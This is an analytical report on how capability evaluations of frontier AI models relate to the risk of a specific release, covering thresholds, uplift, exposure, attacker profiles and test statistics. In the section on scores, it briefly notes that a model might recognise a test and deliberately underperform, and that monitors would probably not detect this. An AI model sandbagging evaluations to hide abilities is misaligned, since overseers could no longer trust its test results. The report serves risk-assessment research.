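# Linking Capability Evaluations of AI Models to the Risk of a Particular Release

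## Capability, uplift, exposure and risk: the terms and the question

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models run capability evaluations, usually before release, to test for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The results inform decisions about whether the company releases the model, to whom and with what protections. But any harm will come from particular people using a particular version of the model. Assessing the risk of a particular release therefore takes further evidence, and developers, regulators and researchers disagree about how much of that evidence to wait for.

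The disagreement mattered little as long as models failed the tests, because if a good test shows that a model cannot help with a weapon, it cannot help anyone with one. Such clear results are becoming less common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers' evaluations no longer rule out a high level of risk from their models' hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting its main safety document, now that models were approaching or reaching the document's critical thresholds.

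### What a capability evaluation measures

The *Frontier Capability Assessments* report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes capability evaluations as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. Some are automated sets of exam questions. In others, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, or volunteers attempt a task with and without it. The automated tests are quick but often give only partial insight. Tests that involve people take longer but produce evidence that applies better outside the test.

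Evaluators want to measure the most a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists the intention not to underestimate a model's capabilities among the policies' shared features. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and the safeguard that blocks the question may later fail. Evaluators therefore often switch safeguards off, supply tools and refine their prompts. The resulting score describes the model in a configuration that most users will never encounter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's account of testing its model GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability, notes that some of its scores reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, rather than the default product.

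Developers then have to turn scores into a judgement about danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may compare the new model with an older one that they already consider safe enough. They may ask experts which step stops most would-be attackers, such as one that requires practical laboratory skill, and test whether the model gets people past it. Or they may have people simulate a long stretch of an attack, some with the model and some without. If the step identified by experts would still stop people even if the model were widely available, the finding applies however the model is released. If the model gets people past that step, the danger depends on who gets the model and what else they need.

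### What a threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards or restraint. Most developers' thresholds appear in a published safety framework. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

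OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

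When a model crosses a threshold, its developer takes on obligations that differ between frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards, while others call for another assessment of overall risk once the safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. In each case the threshold triggers action, and a developer can set a sensible trigger without estimating how much harm a release would cause.

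### Hazard, exposure, uplift and risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that applies safety engineering to AI, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A toxic chemical sealed in a drum in a locked warehouse is a hazard, and the same quantity in a town's water supply is the same hazard, because the chemical is equally toxic in both places. Exposure differs, since nobody touches the chemical in the drum but the whole town drinks the water. Risk, meaning how likely harm is and how severe it would be, is therefore close to nil in the warehouse and high in the town.

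Suppose next that a thief who wants to poison a well steals the drum. The theft gains him very little if every garden shop sells something equally toxic, but it may give him a workable plan he previously lacked if nothing comparable is on sale. The baseline is what he could have done without the drum, and the uplift is how much the drum improves his chances.

Carried over to AI models, the terms have these meanings:

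| Term | Meaning for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The dangerous capability, whether or not anyone can reach it |
| Baseline | What a given person could do without this model, for example with the internet only or with models already available |
| Uplift | The change in that person's success at a harmful task when they have the model, against the stated baseline |
| Exposure | How many people or systems can reach the capability in a given release, how often and under which safeguards |
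| Risk | How likely a given harm is, and how severe |
| Marginal risk | The risk that a release adds beyond what would exist without it |

The comparison with chemicals fails in one respect. People who drink contaminated water are themselves harmed, whereas exposure to an AI capability counts those who can access it, and the victims of misuse are usually other people who may never have used the model. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of risk on its own, since one user with skill and bad intent can matter more than a million without either. Harm can also occur without a malicious user, and OpenAI's account of Astra treats the model's own unauthorised actions as a separate pathway to harm. This is why the definition of exposure includes systems as well as people.

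Uplift varies from person to person. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno pictures an attacker climbing a ladder to a gate. A state programme starts with most of the rungs (money, staff, materials and laboratories), while a novice has few. If a model supplies two more rungs, the state programme may reach the gate while the novice remains far below it. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment also doesn't give either of them centrifuges.

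The baseline can also change. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a model that could replace scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. A new model may show large uplift over that fixed baseline but hardly any over the models people could already use the week before its launch, even though its test scores are the same in both comparisons.

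### What counts as a release

"Release" suggests a launch day, but a model can reach people in several forms, and exposure differs in each.

- **Internal use.** The developer's own staff work with the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in sealed-off environments from internal deployment, where employees use the model for practical work, and from external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.
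- **Vetted users.** The developer opens the model, or its more dangerous functions, to people whom it has approved. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the filters that screen other people's requests for dangerous content.
- **A public service.** Anyone with an account can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model.
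- **Downloadable weights.** The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model what it is. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, retrain it and strip out its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

Internal use has the smallest audience, but it is not necessarily the safest form of deployment. According to Anthropic's policy, staff may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. The company's periodic Risk Reports cover some models deployed only internally, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The required protections can also differ with the audience. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the 2025 text as requiring safeguards against misuse when a model rated High for hacking is released to outsiders, and probably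 safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when the company uses it internally on a large scale.

A single model can be released in more than one of these forms at once. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for hacking and also, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including requests for proof-of-concept attacks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, while a small group of testers had access for advanced security work. A statement about the risk of "the release of Astra" is therefore too vague unless it specifies the release configuration, meaning the access route, the users, the model's tools and permissions, the safeguards and the monitoring.

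### The question and two answers

If a model exceeds a threshold in general, what else must someone show to conclude that this release raises the risk of harm?

One answer is that the threshold result is enough to act on. The possible harms are severe and some would be irreversible, so the clearest proof of danger might come only when the disaster happens. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and more than three weeks after the announcement it concluded that the model had this ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes the approach as a rule for all developers, under which nobody should pass successive capability thresholds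 without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for these thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity doesn't measure who will use a model or for what, so a threshold based on it would be only distantly related to any particular harm.

The opposing answer is that we can learn little about an actual release from a capability result without considering uplift and exposure. Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, and that evaluators should ask what risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would build these considerations into thresholds, deriving those for misuse from expected harm and taking account of the conditions of release. Developers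 partly accept this view. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations as one of several sources for risk assessment, alongside outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release.

Each answer has a drawback. Safeguards triggered by a threshold alone also restrict harmless users, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security. Waiting to measure uplift and exposure means waiting for data that may not exist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that a key input is missing for biological risk, namely expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

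The two sides are also partly arguing about different questions. People can defend a decision to hold a model back under deep uncertainty, but the claim that releasing it will make attacks more likely is a factual one and needs evidence about that release. A developer can consistently hold the model back without making that claim. Problems arise when someone presents the decision as proof of the claim, or treats the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

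### From a test result to a claim about a release

A developer might plan to offer a model that has crossed a threshold for hacking capability as a public service, with refusals switched on. Showing that this launch raises the risk of harm requires an argument with several linked steps.

1. **Claim.** Somebody has to name the actor, the harm, the baseline and the release. Evidence can bear on the statement that criminal gangs with no attack specialist of their own will break into more hospitals next year if this service opens. It can hardly bear on the statement that the model is dangerous.
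2. **Capability result.** What did the model do in the test, and with which tools, prompts and safeguards?
3. **Uplift.** How much more often would such gangs succeed with the model than without it? Success by the model alone on a test does not answer this, because a gang may lack other things that it needs or may already manage without help.
4. **Exposure.** How many of these gangs could reach the capability through the public service, past its refusals, account checks and monitoring, and how often?
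5. **Comparison with alternatives.** Other models, some of them free to download, may offer the gangs nearly the same help. If so, keeping this service closed would prevent few break-ins.
6. **Estimate.** The pieces have to come together in a figure for the added harm, or at least a range, with the uncertainty of each piece carried through.
7. **Standard of proof.** How strong the case must be depends on what it is for. A company that is deciding whether to postpone a launch by a month can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court needs to hold the company liable after a break-in, when the judge will ask whether the product can cause such harm at all and whether it did so in this case.

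## Stating the claim: which actor, which harm, which baseline, which release

A claim that a model is dangerous becomes testable once it specifies the actor, the harm, the baseline and the release configuration. Without these, no result would count against it. If a gang fails to break into a hospital's computers with the model's help, the model might still help a more skilled gang, or be more useful with its refusals switched off.

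Take the worry that a new model will help criminals attack hospitals. A testable version might read:

> Five criminals who understand general hacking concepts but know little about hospital systems spend a week trying to access a hospital's patient records. They succeed more often using the new model through its public service, with refusals and monitoring on, than they would using the tools and AI models available the day before launch.

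Researchers could give comparable groups a replica of a hospital network and compare their results. If the groups with the new model did no better, that would count against the claim. In symbols, the claim is

P(h | a, r) > P(h | a, b)

where the left side is the probability that actor a brings about harm h using release r, and the right side is the same actor's probability with only the baseline b. A score from a capability evaluation supplies neither probability.

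The choice of baseline can greatly change the uplift. Suppose that 2 in 100 such groups would get in using the internet alone, 8 using existing AI models and 9 using the new one. The new model's uplift is then seven percentage points over the internet but only one point over existing models.

The choice of harm matters just as much. CSIS describes a study in which a model greatly improved non-experts' chances of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, and a separate laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The claim that models "help with viruses" doesn't specify the task, so people could cite the first study to support it or the second to dispute it.

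OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, the same Critical rating for hacking as GPT-6 Astra, but the rating does not show how their releases differ. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers. The five criminals could sign up for the standard version of Astra, with its refusals, but to use GPT-6 Cyber they would have to deceive OpenAI during vetting or steal a customer's access.

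Many organisations never specify the actor, harm, baseline and release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and other surrounding software.

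### Describing the actor

Safety frameworks often describe attackers with labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes replacing these labels with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table applies the attributes to three people or organisations that might seek a biological weapon. The biologist, a radicalised graduate researcher, is one of Zhang's examples, and the other two columns are illustrations.

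| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | Novice | Trained biologist | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Prompting an existing service, up to redefining what is possible | Uses a chat service | Little experience beyond chat services | Retrains models |
| Prior domain knowledge | None, up to intuitive mastery | Knows a few concepts | Graduate training in microbiology | Mastery |
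| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster, up to an institution of 100 or more | Alone | Alone | Institution |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources, up to large, sustained facilities | Household equipment | Shared university laboratory | Large facilities of its own |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000, up to more than $10 million | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | More than $10 million |
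| Time horizon | Under a day, up to more than six months | Under a month | One to six months | More than six months |

Financial capacity covers what actors could buy beyond the infrastructure they already control. Zhang bases the financial tiers mainly on the recorded costs of past attacks. The September 11, 2001 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the middle tier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million producing it. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, so a claim about well-funded terrorists applies to few terrorists.

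Each column leads to a different claim about the same model. For the novice, the claim might be that the model gives someone without training enough knowledge and troubleshooting help to produce a known pathogen. That claim is hard to support because the novice has no laboratory and little time to acquire one. The biologist already has the laboratory and much of the knowledge. Zhang suggests that the model would add little as a source of facts and might matter more as a collaborator in planning, so evaluators should set planning tasks and recruit people with doctorates rather than second-year undergraduates.

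A state programme could probably make a known weapon without AI, so the useful claim is that AI would help it make a new weapon or make a known one sooner. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That acknowledgement does not establish that the model would enable a novice to complete even one laboratory procedure.

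The attacker profile also affects how the test should be run. Evaluators sometimes let a model attempt a task many times and count it as solved if any attempt works. Whether they should allow five attempts or a hundred depends on how much money and patience the imagined attacker has. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, showing that models solved more hacking tasks when given larger computing budgets. A test run on a small budget may therefore give a fair estimate of what a teenager could do with the model but greatly understate what a ransomware gang could do.

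Different organisations worry about different attackers. Zhang argues that a shared scheme doesn't require developers to agree on which attackers to worry about, only to state which ones they have in mind. Otherwise two companies can appear to measure the same risk while each is "measuring a delta against a different zero".

The taxonomy still needs work. Zhang places the graduate researcher in the tier for people who can run and control their own copy of a model, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chat services, which fits the tier below. Zhang also places a criminal group of five in the tier for actors who own and control their infrastructure, although the group rents its infrastructure. If the designer's own examples fit loosely, two evaluators may well code the same attacker differently, and Zhang reports no trial to test this. The six attributes also describe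 only capacity. Any estimate of risk also needs the number of such people and how many of them want to cause harm.

### How far the actor still has to go

A profile describes where an actor starts, and the CSIS picture of a ladder and a gate adds how far the actor still has to go. CSIS defines the gate as the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, so a gate can't be defined until both the harm and the actor are named. The height of a gate represents the difficulty of causing the harm, not its severity. For example, an attack that kills thousands may need less skill than one that quietly alters a single well-guarded database.

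Recent work on viruses shows why the starting point matters. CSIS reports that in 2026 researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This shows that AI can now design working viruses, but the researchers were experts who used specially adapted models, computational filters, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice with the same software would still lack nearly all of that, while a well-equipped laboratory might need only the software.

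CSIS proposes that evaluators identify the bottleneck the model eases and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also record which human steps and physical constraints remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. In the hospital claim, a model that cuts the time needed for a break-in from a month to a week matters a great deal to criminals who give up after a week, but hardly at all to a patient intelligence service.

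The ladder is misleading if taken too literally, because it treats the requirements for an attack as interchangeable, and often they aren't. An actor who has no pathogen can't make up for that with more advice on handling one. The picture also shows an actor either reaching a gate or not, whereas most actual attempts have some chance of success. It helps in choosing which claim to test, but it does not replace the two probabilities in the formula.

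### What developers' thresholds measure

Developers' published thresholds specify only some of the actor, harm, baseline and release. They also differ in whether they concern capability, uplift, contribution, or the risk of a particular deployment with its users and safeguards. Contribution is a weaker idea than uplift, because a model can contribute to a harm that the actor could have caused without it.

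OpenAI's Preparedness Framework switches between these from one threshold to the next.

| OpenAI threshold | What it concerns | Actor named | Baseline named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Uplift in creating known threats | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enabling a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production cycle without human help | An expert, for the new threat | None |
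| Cybersecurity, High | Capability to automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or to automate the finding and exploiting of flaws | None | None |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Capability to attack hardened systems without human guidance | None | None |
| AI self-improvement, High | Speeding up research as much as a very capable assistant for every researcher would | OpenAI's own researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |
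| AI self-improvement, Critical | Capability to automate AI research fully | None | The pace of progress in 2024, for one of two alternative tests |

The threshold for novices comes closest to a complete claim. It specifies an actor and a harm, and the assistance must be "counterfactual", meaning that it enables novices to do something they could not have done with the tools of 2021. That baseline includes search engines and textbooks but predates ChatGPT, so a model could cross the threshold without adding much to what novices can do today.

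OpenAI also uses a counterfactual condition to choose which kinds of danger to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused at the same scale, by the same actor or at the same cost with existing tools (the example is again tools available in 2021). This condition applies to a whole category, such as biological weapons, so meeting it does not show that any single model adds to the danger.

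OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds depend on what the model can do without people. OpenAI said that Astra reached the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access", which specifies what the model was given but not an attacker or a baseline. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold has a gap, because a model might massively boost human hackers well before it automates their work.

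OpenAI considers deployment at a separate stage. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the framework provides for judging how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", taking safeguards into account. OpenAI later said that, from training onwards, it checks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and people's access to it. The announcement that a model is Critical therefore gives the result of the threshold stage, not the likelihood of harm from a given release. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision that would better reflect the environments in which models operate.

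Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, both name an actor. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so it is worded as a threshold for contribution. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Zhang quotes the policy's example of an actor, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A footnote to CB-2 sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which makes CB-2 a threshold for uplift. This baseline is more demanding than OpenAI's because the team would already have a capable chatbot.

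Google DeepMind (2025) uses critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added tracked capability levels. Both sets of levels concern capability, but the company also describes a wider assessment in which it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. Zhang found that, for weapons of mass destruction, the September 2025 version of the framework refers to "low to medium resourced actors" but does not specify the academic degree, budget or number of months that an evaluator would need to recruit test participants to represent such actors.

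Meta's April 2026 framework uses human experts as its baseline for hacking. The wording Zhang quotes concerns discoveries that would take expert teams a month or more on average, made at significantly lower cost or in less time. A large saving over experts does not establish how much the model would help a criminal who could never have hired them. However, Meta also commits to modeling adversaries whose capabilities reflect the specific deployment context, so the assessment takes the release into account.

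The most concrete attacker profile in Zhang's survey of twelve developers comes from Magic, a small AI company. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could build a test around that description. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either hacking or weapons of mass destruction.

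A threshold that names an actor and a baseline also needs to specify how much assistance counts. OpenAI quantifies severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but not the "meaningful" assistance to a novice. If novices' success rate rose from 1% to 2%, one reader could call that a doubling and another could call it negligible, and both readings would fit OpenAI's wording.

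This kind of vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The scores cover written commitments rather than practice, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. Even so, a threshold without a measurable condition is hard to use as evidence, because a company can largely determine whether it has been crossed by choosing how to interpret it.

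### What laws and official guidance measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on managing misuse risk. CSIS describes the guidance as taking a marginal-risk approach, so an evaluator who follows it has to choose a baseline before they can interpret the test results.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of their reach or their foreseeable harms. Because the definition includes both capability and reach, it covers hazard and, to some extent, exposure, but it does not specify an attacker or a baseline. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which, as Stelling and colleagues explain, they supply their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

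According to Zhang, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to have safety policies and to disclose information about their evaluations. Disclosure lets outsiders check a claim only if the developer also states which attacker and which baseline it assumed. The wording matters legally in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation, and a violation is even harder to prove when a threshold has no number.

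OpenAI uses a single governance document to meet both California's SB 53 and the European code, although SB 53 is worded in terms of contribution. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level assistance with a biological weapon. A model could contribute materially to an attack that would have happened without it, so the definition does not require proof of uplift.

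However, SB 53's definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The baseline for information is therefore roughly what someone could find in a library or on the internet without using a foundation model. The exclusion does not apply merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, even if that chatbot is free to download.

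The exclusion is narrower than it may look, because a model can do more than repeat published facts. A textbook may contain every fact in a model's answer, but the model can also use a photograph of a failed experiment to suggest what went wrong. It is open to argument whether such tailored advice is "substantially similar" to the textbook. To produce results that bear on the Californian definition, an evaluator would need a control group with access to the internet but no AI models. To measure what a new release adds today, the evaluator would need a control group with access to the models people already use.

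## What crossing a capability threshold shows

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had met OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described this finding as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but the finding was only that Astra had reached a level of capability. OpenAI claimed separately that the model's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

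Even the finding about capability takes some inference, because a score is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

### Why a score can be too low or too high

Evaluators can record only the ability they draw out of a model, through a process called elicitation. Scores are therefore usually lower bounds on a model's ability, according to *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A motivated user with time and money may get more from the same model through better tools, better prompts or extra training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's main report on testing the model, gives the same caveat about its results.

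Refusals can also lower a model's score below its actual ability. On a 60-question test of the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real performance on this test lies somewhere between the two scores, and so does the threshold, so the test cannot show whether Astra reaches it.

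Leaked answers can inflate scores. If a test's questions and solutions end up in a model's training data, the model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had leaked. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed more recently, in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it is very unlikely to have memorised.

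A harder problem is construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. OpenAI assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it tests whether models can troubleshoot experiments. On 322 virology questions, Astra scored 56%, while 36 virologists averaged 22%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 45%, even with refusals counted as correct, which was below the 54% mark OpenAI set from the scores of 19 scientists with doctorates. Depending on which result they saw, a reader could conclude that Astra troubleshoots better or worse than strong experts. Neither test has a novice do laboratory work, and SecureBio acknowledges that the link between test performance and potential for harm is poorly understood.

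A test also stops distinguishing between models once every new model passes it. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High biological capability, but OpenAI thinks two of the four may be saturated in this way and is considering retiring them. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's testing, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of the tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls.

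Finally, a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. OpenAI's experiments suggest that if Astra tried to conceal an ability, the company's monitors would probably not reliably detect the attempt, which makes a low score harder to trust.

### Showing a capability and ruling it out

One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something under the conditions of the test. In an expert-led assessment, Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Better prompts aren't needed to establish a capability the model has already shown, but a failure might be due to poor prompts. According to SecureBio, a finding that a model lacks a capability is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

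Showing that a model has a capability is easier than ruling it out, but it is less informative for anyone assessing a release. A demonstrated capability does not settle the questions of uplift and exposure. Soundly ruling out the capability would settle both, but the evaluation would have to cover everything a later user might try, including retraining the model if its weights can be downloaded.

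Recent conclusions that a model falls below a threshold rest on several steps of inference. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It concluded the same about Claude Sonnet 5.5 because Sonnet was less capable on most tests. Anthropic gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, only automated tests in this area, without the human experts and participants it uses to evaluate its leading models. The reasoning is sensible, but overall capability is an imperfect guide to any single skill. Haiku predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than two stronger models on part of one test, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 and highlighted how much that conclusion depended on labour-intensive evaluations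 by people.

### What a clean run of tests is worth

Suppose evaluators have a model attack a replica of a hospital network 100 times, and it never gets in. If its true success rate per attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the highest success rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

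p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 failed attempts, the model's success rate could still be about 3%.

That matters because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts would pass this test about nine times out of ten. A gang that used it for 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

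Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests of how often a model gives a harmful answer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A public service that received 10,000 such requests a day could then give as many as 57 harmful answers daily. Evaluators would need 2,995 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers from a model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully.

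The number of trials is only one of Kaur's three conditions for applying a test result to real use. The test inputs must also resemble those the model will receive in use, and good behaviour must carry over to rewordings and new kinds of attack. Public tests often fall short of these conditions. Their prompts tend to come in families of near-paraphrases, which provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within families, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur also compared two public tests with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those users were mostly ordinary people, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent attackers.

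Kaur still treats a clean run as informative when the suspected rate of harmful answers is high. A clean run on AdvBench is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer for judging whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or half that. For rates of one in 1,000 or half that, the single harmful answer is stronger evidence. One reproducible example shows that a model can produce a particular dangerous output, while a clean run is little evidence that it can't.

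Better testing can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. If a team of attackers would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a new model lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a standard test would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about harmful answers that occur once in 1,000. But the developer can know that a team is this good only by trying it on a model already known to have the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

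### A threshold based on uplift

Better scores from the model alone would still not account for the person using it. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to define a threshold that does. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports a study in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks in writing, with or without an unreleased model. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. The nuclear scenario, which involved smuggling material rather than building a bomb, had no minimum education requirement.

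One group planned with ordinary internet search, then revised their plans with the model in a second session. Another group used only search, and a third had the model from the start. This allowed two comparisons, one between plans written from scratch with and without the model, and one between the first group's original and revised plans. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones involved the model.

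The study counted uplift as material if at least one score improved in both comparisons by a statistically significant amount that was also at least 10% of the scoring range. Its three other criteria required that at least 10% of the assisted plans reflect expert-level instruction, that over 70% involve interactive technical guidance, and that the average estimated chance of success exceed a bar based on past plots. The model met the technical guidance criterion in every domain, which is unsurprising because a conversation qualified if one response contained both a technical keyword and an instructional keyword.

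| Domain | Material uplift over search | Plans rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (bar) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The chemical results show why uplift needs to be measured separately from the quality of the model's instruction. Experts rated 69% of the assisted chemical plans as expert-level, slightly more than in the radiological domain, but the model did not produce material uplift over internet search. An evaluator who looked only at instruction quality would have flagged all four domains instead of one.

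The bars for success are less convincing. The chemical bar is high because 214 of 387 past chemical plots led to use of an agent, and the radiological bar is low because only 3 of 42 did. The 11% result for chemical plans would have cleared the radiological bar. The bars also apply to assisted plans without subtracting what people managed through search, so a model could meet them while contributing little. In the test for revised plans, no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could come partly from the extra four hours of work.

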